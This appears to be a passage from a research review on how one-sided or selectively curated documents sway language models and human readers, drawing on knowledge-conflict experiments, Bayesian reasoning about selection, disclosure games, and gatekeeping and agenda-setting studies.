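These results have two limits. The "document" was a single blunt sentence, whereas a real report on a real dispute gives a model much more to weigh. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the sentence replaced one wrong answer with another.

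Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used whole passages and first established what each model would answer without them. They asked every question in several wordings and kept it only if the model answered consistently and rejected the alternative. Then they showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party.

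On tasks that required the model's own knowledge, the passage was only a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Each question had four options, so 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 had already shown that it could answer these questions, but the passage drew it away from its own answers despite instructions to ignore the passage.

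In the opposite task, Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from the passage, and every model did worse when the passage contradicted its training. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its training. Instructions alone could not make models fully ignore either the passage or their training. When the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, the contradiction made almost no difference.

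The studies that produced GPT-5.2's 33.7% and GPT-5.5's 6% differ too much in design to show whether newer models resist misleading documents better. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned that the document might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used full passages, which probably influence a model more. They also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the overall scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage.

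### Plausibility, repetition and how well the model knows the fact

GPT-5.2's recovery from 33.7% to 71.8% shows that a document's influence depends on how believable it is. This is mostly reassuring for curators, since an absurd document does less damage than a plausible one. But it gives no protection against the accurate, one-sided documents of the previous experiments, which are plausible by design.

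Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. The effect of unrelated text varied by model. In one older model with 2.8 billion parameters, a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, unrelated text restored the correct answer.

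Models also rely more on a claim when it is repeated, even if the repetition adds nothing new. Sun and colleagues compared a passage that came with an explanation against the same passage repeated to equal length. Repetition raised reliance on the passage about as much as the explanation did, or more. When models had to weigh two sources, a disproportionate number of their remaining mistakes favoured the answer that appeared more often. A corpus that contains a press release and several newspaper rewrites of it may therefore give the release extra influence, even if nobody intended that.

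How well the model knows a fact also matters. Jeripity Venkata measured this by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page, assuming that popular subjects appear more often in training text. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the contradicting sentence for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 71% of the best-known ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 85% and 54%. Gemini's rate hardly varied. Fouilhé and colleagues found the pattern clearly in 17 of their 31 models, but it was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. This may be because a model trained on enough text learns even rare facts firmly, so popularity no longer makes a difference.

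A model may also follow a document because it knows nothing that contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking the same questions without any false statement. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so they had accepted false authors out of ignorance. For this reason, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) asks each model every question five times without evidence. Its conflict test then uses only evidence that contradicts knowledge the model has already shown.

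Size has a less consistent effect than the early work suggested. Across all 31 models, larger ones did rely more on memory. But the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant lowered that reliance by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 points in one version of Ministral-3. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the wording of the question changed one model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 points (their abstract gives 80). So no single percentage can describe how far a given model follows its documents in general.

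In programming, a model's weights can override even a direct correction. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters write short Python programs. They then told the models that a function in their solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and asked again. The models kept using it in the great majority of cases. On questions about Olympic winners the same models mostly accepted whatever the prompt stated, while on capital cities they mostly kept their own answers. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and leading ones may well handle a deprecated function better. But a firm that adds new coding rules to its corpus should still check that the assistant applies them, because documents have the least effect on well-established habits from training.

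### From artificial conflicts to real documents

Most of these studies used false statements written for the test, and real corpora contain few of them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote lecture, describes her group's work on documents that real searches retrieved to fact-check claims. These documents rarely conflicted with the model's knowledge, and artificial tests exaggerated how often models reject what they read. Models made more use of fact-checkers' articles, probably because these address the claim directly and in assertive language. They used long documents less faithfully.

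The group also compared facts that never change with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models gave way less easily on the last two, although one might expect the reverse because their training contained several versions of those facts. They accepted a false document about a fixed fact more readily than a new document about a changeable one, which is a problem for anyone who keeps a corpus mainly to bring an agent up to date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a measure of change, but that sample consisted almost entirely of stable facts, such as who wrote a book.

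These findings are harder to apply to contested questions. In training, a model reads many arguments about driving charges and may come away leaning one way, but not with an answer that a document could flatly contradict. That should give the documents more influence, and the large gaps between the opposite corpora fit this idea. But Augenstein's group saw resistance on disputed facts, which points the other way. Nobody has yet tested several realistic corpora, several models and both kinds of instruction on the same contested questions, so the balance between documents and model remains uncertain there.

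A model's training can also affect the measurement, because many of these experiments use one model to grade another. Sun and colleagues found that the grader's own knowledge interferes. They asked GPT-4o only to decide whether an answer about treating toothache at home agreed with a reference answer. The answer matched its deliberately absurd source, which recommended sandpaper and motor oil, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. They measured agreement on 50 examples with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders, and 0.90 among the humans.

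### Political fact-checking

When questions have a checkable answer, researchers can instead compare the effect of better documents with the effect of a more capable model. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating of each claim on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

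The study tested four ways of improving on a standard model that saw only the claim and who had made it. Some models could reason at length before answering, and some could search the web. All of them were also tested with a curated corpus of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, from which the system retrieved the closest few for each claim. The fourth way combined web search with the summaries.

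The score is macro F1, the average over the six labels of F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For each label, precision P is the proportion of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall R is the proportion of claims with that label that the model labelled correctly. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
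| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |

Reasoning added little. Web search helped the two GPT models a great deal but didn't help the Gemini models, because the Gemini models hardly ever cited a source. The curated summaries raised nearly every model's score to between 0.8 and 0.92. Across all the tests with summaries, scores rose by an average of 233%. Without any documents, GPT-4o chose the right label for 27% of the claims, although it could also reply that it lacked information. Answering "False" every time would have been right for 31%.

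The variance can be split the same way here, with "no summaries" and "six summaries" in place of the two corpora. For the 13 models without web search, the documents account for about 87% of the variation in scores, the model for 10% and the interaction for 3%, again newly calculated from the published scores. Most of the model's share comes from the two smallest Llama models, which made poor use of the summaries. Among the larger models, scores depended far more on whether the model had the summaries than on which model it was.

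However, PolitiFact was both the curator and the source of the correct answers. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of the claims. A model could therefore copy the verdict from the matching summary without weighing any evidence. Models that searched the web had some of the same advantage, as GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

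DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because the summaries left so little to reason about. The scores measure agreement with PolitiFact, so a model could score well either by understanding the evidence or by deferring to the verdict. Removing the verdict line from each summary would show how well a model judges claims from the evidence alone. Reversing it would show how often a model follows a curator who is wrong, and the results for models told to use only the document suggest that most would.

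The gain is also limited to claims that the curator has already judged. PolitiFact had published its articles on most of the test claims long before the test. On the day a politician makes a new claim, no summary exists, and the system retrieves articles about other claims instead. The models were supposed to reply "not enough information" when the relevant article was missing, but they often gave a verdict anyway.

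## What should an agent conclude from evidence that someone else selected?

Most of the experiments so far measured how much answers change when the documents change, but how much they should change depends on how someone chose the documents. Five accurate studies on one side of a dispute are strong evidence if they are a random sample of the research, but may be almost no evidence if someone searched specifically for studies on that side.

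Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the reader would receive this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would receive it if the claim is false. Both probabilities depend on the content of the evidence and on how it reached the reader.

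### Twenty studies, five documents

Suppose that twenty studies have tested the claim that driving charges reduce trade in city-centre shops. Each study finds a loss of trade (a positive result) with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Eight are positive and twelve negative. A positive study multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a negative one divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, the full record brings them to 1.5⁸/1.5¹² = 0.20, which is a probability of about 0.16 that the claim is true.

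The residents' association opposes the charge and puts five of the positive studies in its corpus. Every study is real and accurately reported, but a reader who treats them as a random sample multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and reaches a probability of about 0.88.

If the reader knows that the association picked five positive studies out of the twenty, they learn only that at least five positive studies exist. The chance of that is 99.97% if the claim is true and 94.9% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.05 and the probability that the claim is true stays near 0.51.

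Other selection rules lead to different conclusions. If the association had included every positive study among the twenty, five positives would mean that the other fifteen studies were negative, and the claim would almost certainly be false.

| How the five positive studies reached the reader | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| As a random sample | 7.59 | 0.88 |
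| Someone picked five positives from ten studies | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Someone picked five positives from twenty studies | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Someone passed on every positive among twenty studies | 0.017 | 0.02 |

The documents are the same in every row. Nothing in their text could tell an agent which row applies.

Readers seldom know the selection rule, but even a small suspicion of selection should change their conclusion a good deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody picked the five studies from the twenty for their results, and that otherwise they are a random sample. The probability that the claim is true is then about 62%, compared with 88% if the sample is certainly random. Five positives in a row are rare in a random sample (8% if the claim is true, 1% if it is false) but nearly certain if somebody picked them, so they raise the probability of selection from 10%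 to 71%. Complete agreement among retrieved documents is therefore a reason to ask who chose them.

The arithmetic treats the studies as independent and equally good, and it works only for claims that are true or false. On a contested question, such as whether to introduce the charge, an agent can use it to assess the checkable parts but not to decide how much each consideration should count.

### What a sceptical reader can recover

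Economists have studied when readers see through selective disclosure. In the classic result of Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing all the evidence. Economists call this unraveling. The sender in these models can stay silent but cannot lie, and the receiver knows what the sender could have shown and assumes the worst about anything missing.

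The residents' association would face such a reader if everyone knew that it held all twenty studies and had room to include them. If it showed only five positive studies, the reader would conclude that it had no sixth and settle on 0.02. Showing all eight would raise the reader's figure to 0.16, which is better for the association's case, so it would show all eight and the reader would learn the full record.

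Unraveling fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that there is no more. An agent that reads retrieved documents is usually in this position. It doesn't know how many studies exist or how many the curator had, and a sixth positive study might have ranked below the cut-off. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) adds that the sender must also be able to prove news better than what the receiver already expects. A corpus of published studies can meet this condition, unlike a corpus of unsupported opinions.

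Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who commits in advance to a rule for producing information, and a receiver who knows the rule. In their example, a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and 30% of defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It therefore incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, despite knowing the design and reasoning perfectly.

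The judge's beliefs are right on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Correcting for selection protects a reader from being systematically wrong, but the curator still influences decisions by determining what there is to learn. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that a sender who can commit to a rule always does at least as well as one who decides after seeing the evidence. But *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that, in a broad class of games, voluntary disclosure can produce approximately any outcome that commitment could. An organisation that publishes a strict inclusion policy for its corpus may therefore still steer its readers.

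### Readers who take the sample at face value

These models assume that receivers think about what they have not seen. Many people don't, an error researchers call selection neglect. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for it in a laboratory where participants knew exactly how the selection worked. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these.

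In one round of an experiment, the six numbers to be averaged were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Participants who guessed that the average was above 100 saw only the first four, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The median estimate was 120. In a control group, where the screen showed 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110. Of the participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half.

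In Enke's experiment everyone knew the selection rule. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied what people knew about it. Each participant's urn held 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls and showed all the red ones but only one in ten of the blue ones.

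| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That the computer did not show some draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about selection | 56.6% |

The right frequency was one in three. Giving participants the exact rule removed the error, but a general warning made hardly any difference. Participants in every group grew more confident over the rounds. Their samples contained far more red balls than random draws from an urn with at most 60 could plausibly produce, but they did not use this as a clue.

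Selection neglect, the failure to account for how evidence was chosen, can be worse when the choosing is done well. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people made investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. Selection neglect was more severe when those other people were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors reject more of the bad projects. A curator with good judgement could mislead a naive reader in the same way, by filtering out the failures that would show how often a kind of project fails.

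### Propaganda made of real studies

From the 1950s, the tobacco industry publicised independent research that happened to favour its position. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this strategy to test whether it could work without fraud. In the simulation, scientists compare a familiar treatment that succeeds half the time with a new one that, unknown to them, succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists who favour the new treatment try it n times per round, share their results and update by Bayes' rule. Policy makers, who start out doubtful about the new treatment and run no tests, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that went against the new treatment.

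Across a wide range of settings, every scientist became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The policy makers also used Bayes' rule, but they treated the propagandist's results as if nobody had chosen them.

Small studies help the propagandist most because they more often point to the wrong conclusion. When the 55% treatment is tested, fewer than half the patients have successes in 26% of ten-patient tests, about 13% of 100-patient tests, and less than 0.1% of 1,000-patient tests. In another version, the propagandist funds studies and publishes only the convenient ones. With money for 1,000 observations, the propagandist does best by funding 1,000 studies of one patient each.

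Policy makers who listened to more of the scientists were harder to mislead. But when they listened to a fixed number, enlarging the scientific community often made them easier to mislead, because it gave the propagandist more stray results to choose from. A large literature likewise gives a curator more material for either side. Some of the effect came from policy makers receiving the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained.

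They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment. The same problem arises with the twenty studies, where four positive and four negative studies give a probability of 0.5 but the full record gives 0.16. Reporting equal numbers on each side represents the evidence fairly only if the evidence is evenly split.

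### Do language models correct for selection?

The best evidence so far comes from *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a game in which 30 models divided defensive strength among seven components of a drone, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. The models could inspect damage only on drones that came back. In some scenarios a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna seems sensible but lowers survival. An agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submitted a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 more.

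| Way of working | Survival with selection bias | Survival without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working over several turns | 63.8% | 72.5% | 8.7 points |
| Model answering in one turn | 65.4% | 72.6% | 7.2 points |

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents lost more because early biased observations led them to run experiments that produced more biased data. That is plausible, but the gap between the two differences is small. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% over all scenarios, while the best possible designs would reach 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the hidden cause, as scored by three judge models whose ratings agreed only moderately on this measure. More computation for reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8% by default and 65.4% at its highest setting.

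The simulator mistakenly showed some agents the scenarios' names, which could include words such as "trap". Survival averaged 18.5 points higher in trials where agents repeated the name in their reports than in trials run after the researchers hid the names. Models can apparently use information about how their data arose, although a scenario's name may reveal more than a general warning would.

The game is only indirect evidence about documents, because enemy fire selected the evidence, which consisted of damage reports instead of arguments, and the agents could run their own tests. The 30 models tested did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

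Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly with documents. In one condition, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same five retrieved documents as before, but warned it that the set might be unbalanced and might over-represent one position. They also told it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

| Average share of added documents | Added documents are | Score without warning | Score with warning |
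|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | For | +0.297 | +0.167 |
| 14.4% | Against | −0.234 | −0.215 |
| 18.9% | For | +0.373 | +0.256 |
| 18.9% | Against | −0.325 | −0.291 |

At the higher share, the warning reduced the gap between the two corpora from 0.698 to 0.547, so about four-fifths of the curator's effect remained. Most of the reduction came from the supporting documents. Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the warned scores, so the small changes for the opposing documents may be due to chance.

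This experiment doesn't show whether the model can reason about selection. The warning left out which side the additions favoured and how many there were, and the model still had to answer only from the documents. The warning also included an instruction to give an even-handed answer, which a model can follow without inferring anything about what is missing.

No published experiment seems to have told a model the exact rule someone used to filter its documents and then compared its conclusion with the correct one. The twenty studies would make a simple test. Researchers could give a model five positive studies with no explanation, with a vague warning or with the full rule, and ask for a probability each time. With the full rule, the right answer is 0.51. If models resemble López-Pérez and colleagues' participants, they would get close to 0.51 only when given the full rule.

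Related experiments suggest that models often don't act on information about their sources. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which report it favoured. GPT-6 Sol also identified the better source, and it changed its choice every time the records were swapped. Stating a principle for weighing sources raised the response to the swap by 39 and 47 percentage points in two other 27-billion-parameter models. So a system's instructions probably need to cover both how the documents were chosen and what the model should do about it.

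In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models that recognised a source as untrustworthy still used it, even when told to ignore it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in the role of a juror reached different conviction rates when the same evidence came in a different order. This happened even when they were instructed to follow Bayes' rule, under which the order of fixed evidence does not matter.

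Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that models, like people, use the information in front of them accurately but neglect where it came from and how it was sampled, because nothing in their design checks this. The theory fits the drone game and Qwen's failure to respond to sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol responded fully to those records, which suggests that the neglect isn't built into every language model, though responding to a source's record is easier than working out what a curator left out.

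### Does a model already know what is missing?

A language model has read far more than any curator can supply, so it can sometimes recognise a one-sided folder. If it knows the twelve negative studies from training, five positive ones should not mislead it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, rejected hydroxychloroquine without any documents. But a model can use such knowledge only if its instructions allow it to use more than the folder.

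Even then, the model has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it learned the full record in training, so it starts at a probability of 0.16, and it then reads the five positive studies. Its starting estimate already reflects all twenty studies, including these five, so it should stay at 0.16. If it treats the five as new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 7.6 and ends at 0.60, wrongly rating the claim more likely true than false. The earlier experiments on knowledge conflict, in which models often gave up correct answers after reading a plausible passage, suggest that this is a real danger.

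The literature a model learned from may also be selected, because journals publish positive results more readily than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that this makes models misjudge how often things work. It proposes comparing the share of positive results in each field's journals with the success rate in trial registries, to see whether models make larger errors in fields where the two differ more. The size of the effect is unknown until someone runs that comparison. If journals had rejected the twelve negative studies, the model would have trained on only the eight positive ones, and would be as misled as the association's readers despite its broad reading.

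A model's background knowledge helps least with private or recent material, such as a firm's incident reports or the replies to last month's council consultation on driving charges. An agent may know that such charges have opponents and suspect that their letters are missing from the curator's collection. But it cannot know how many people wrote or what they said unless it can search elsewhere, and even then its own queries may be one-sided.

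## What has research on news editors and public agendas found?

Newspaper readers also depend on evidence that somebody else selected. In 1949, one man at the *Peoria Star* in Illinois chose the national and international news for about 30,000 families. Three news agencies sent him far more than he could print. For a week that February, he kept every story he rejected and wrote his reasons on them after each night's work. David Manning White, a journalism researcher, published the results in 1950 and called the man "Mr. Gates", after "gatekeeper", the psychologist Kurt Lewin's word for a person who decides what passes through a channel. White (1964) reprinted the study in *The "Gatekeeper"* with comments on later work.

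### What Mr. Gates rejected

The agencies sent 11,910 column inches of news that week, and Mr. Gates printed 1,297, or about 11%. White counted 1,333 reasons for the rejections. Almost half, 640, concerned space, and another 172 were that he was waiting for a later version. He called stories uninteresting 104 times and objected to the writing 80 times. Only 18 notes mentioned propaganda or politics, such as "He's too Red". Arrival time mattered too, because a story that could make the front page at eight in the evening might not be worth the remaining space at eleven.

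The editor listed some of his prejudices for White: President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". During the week of the study, all three agencies sent him a complaint by an American cardinal about press coverage of the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. He rejected it three times, twice as propaganda. He also said he preferred stories that fitted his paper's editorial policies, so some of the selection reflected the organisation's preferences rather than his own.

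White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective". That fits the cardinal's complaint, but the notes about space show that most rejections had a more ordinary cause. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, add that later writers quoted the few openly political notes far more often than their number justified. They also argue that White overstated the power of an editor who could choose only from what the agencies sent.

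Paul Snider repeated the study with the same editor, Mr. Gates, in October 1966. According to Spetz's Swedish summary, *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (1967), the newspaper now took only one agency's service, so Mr. Gates could no longer pick the best of three versions. He received 1,971 column inches over five days and used 32% of them. War news had risen from 6% to 18% of what he printed, because of Vietnam, and human interest stories had fallen from 23% to 14%. Lack of space was still the most common reason for rejection. Mr. Gates told Snider that he had needed to overcome personal feelings about religion and politics, and he thought he had managed to be neutral.

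### Editors who copy the mix they receive

The mix of news he printed resembled the mix he received. The researchers McCombs and Shaw ranked seven categories of news by how much the agencies sent and by how much he used. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.64 in 1949 and 0.80 in 1966. To explain the resemblance, Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, suggested that editors might take their proportions from the agencies, or that both might have the same idea of what makes news.

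To separate the explanations, they asked 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio to choose 21 stories from each of two files of 98. One file had equal numbers of stories in every category, and the other had roughly the proportions that Mr. Gates used to receive. Journalism staff had rated the stories beforehand so the researchers could make each category equally newsworthy in both files.

| Category | Even file: share supplied | Even file: share chosen | Uneven file: share supplied | Uneven file: share chosen |
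|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

The correlation between the editors' choices from the two files was about zero, which suggests that they did not bring a fixed idea of the right mix, since that would have led them to choose similar proportions from both. Political stories made up 10% of their choices from one file and 22% from the other. The editors did have some preferences of their own. Both times, international news's share of their choices was only a little over half its share of the file. The correlations are rough because there were only seven categories, but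 the result is striking for people who had edited wire news for seven and a half years on average. It also fits Gieber's (1956) work on wire editors at 16 Wisconsin newspapers, who, by White's account, did not examine the incoming news critically.

Editors who copy the mix of news can still choose different stories. Whitney and Becker cite a study of six small Michigan papers in which all six used the same story in only eight of 764 cases.

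A retrieval-grounded agent is in Mr. Gates's position, because it uses a handful of items from a large supply. The curator is in the position of the news agency, which determined the proportions of different kinds of news in that supply. Editors could have used their own judgement to correct those proportions, but mostly they didn't.

### Which issues, and which aspects of them

Agenda-setting is the theory that the attention news media give to an issue affects how important the public thinks it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested this empirically in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters who had not yet committed to a candidate what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. Across the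 five main campaign issues, the correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' concerns was about 0.97.

That is close to perfect, but it comes from only five issues and from voters' combined answers, so it doesn't show that any single voter's priorities matched the news. It also doesn't show that the news shaped voters' priorities. Editors may have followed their readers' concerns, or both may have responded to the same events. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982) that the many studies copying this one had produced "considerable confusion". Studies that followed media coverage and public concern over several years gave more consistent support.

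*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how later studies extended the theory to cover which aspects of an issue seem important, as well as which issues do. Two newspapers could publish the same number of articles about the driving charge, one mostly about clean air and the other mostly about shops losing customers. Their readers might agree that the charge is an important issue but think of different things when they judge it.

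An editor can be selective without noticing. White told Reese and Ballinger about a summer he spent editing Westbrook Pegler, a very conservative columnist. The managing editor remarked that Pegler's columns had been getting shorter. White, a liberal, had been cutting sentences and whole paragraphs, and could not say whether he had done it knowingly. He defended the cuts as protecting readers from offence, and his boss accepted that.

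News coverage can also change the standards people use to make judgements, an effect called priming. If the news covers defence heavily, viewers may judge the president mainly by his record on defence, even if their opinion of that record stays the same.

### Experiments that changed the news

Iyengar and colleagues tested both effects by altering television news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to a university office on six consecutive days. They filled in questionnaires on the first and last days, and on the other four watched what they believed was the previous evening's newscast. The researchers had added real archived stories about one problem to these newscasts. The participants thought the study was about how people rate news programmes.

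In the first experiment, 13 people saw stories about weaknesses in American defence and 15 saw none. Those who saw the stories ranked defence sixth of eight national problems at the start and second at the end, while its rank in the other group hardly changed. In the second experiment, with 44 people, coverage raised defence from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second. Coverage of inflation did not move it up the ranking, but viewers already rated it 18.5 out of 20.

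The evidence for priming was less consistent. In the second experiment, the correlation between people's rating of President Carter on defence and their rating of his overall performance was 0.88 among those who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. In the first experiment, however, the result for his competence was the opposite of the one predicted.

Viewers who mentally argued with the news stories changed their priorities less, and most of them already knew a lot about politics. How much viewers remembered of the stories made no difference.

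These experiments were small. The researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a version of the news, but their statistical tests treat each viewer as a separate case, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* later added more experiments and backed them with opinion surveys. Bartels, in *Messages Received*, considered such laboratory work the most convincing evidence of media effects up to then, but doubted how far it applied outside the laboratory.

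To measure the effect of real news coverage, researchers need outlets to publish on a random schedule. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment by King, Schneer and White (2017) that did this with 33 mostly small American outlets. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a policy area such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two similar, quiet weeks and randomly chose which one the articles would appear in. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area.

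Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day and had returned to normal by about the sixth. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 more posts than they otherwise would have, an increase of 10.4% over a normal week. King, Schneer and White report 62.7% because they compare the week's extra posts with one normal day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles took. This may be because some people changed their minds, or only because different people spoke up. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

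Anand and colleagues measured what individual readers believed after seeing a news story. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and showed volunteers a copy of its front page with either a true story or a false one. In the crime experiment, with 3,251 participants, the true story reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row and the false one that it had risen. Of those who saw the true story, 68.5% said correctly that crime had fallen, against 35.2% of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 points. The difference was 23.7 points when the same stories appeared as paid content from a site the researchers had invented.

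Yet the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt after dark or whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap found the same pattern. Participants saw only one short item and answered at once, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a year of one-sided coverage. They do suggest that readers' opinions are harder to change than their factual beliefs. By contrast, a few one-sided documents were enough to change the stance of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Unlike newspaper readers, those models had been told to answer only from the documents.

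### Experiments with search rankings

The order of search results can influence people even when no results are hidden. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said whom they would vote for, used an imitation search engine, and chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some groups saw the pages that favoured one candidate listed first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

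Their measure of this, which they call vote manipulation power, is

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who, before searching, supported the candidate their group's ranking favoured, added up over all the groups with a biased ranking, and x′ is the same total after searching. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig works through one early experiment with 34 people in each group. Where the ranking favoured candidate A, A's supporters rose from 8 to 22. Where it favoured candidate B, B's supporters rose from 23 to 24. So x is 8 + 23 = 31, x′ is 22 + 24 = 46, and the VMP is 15/31, or 48%.

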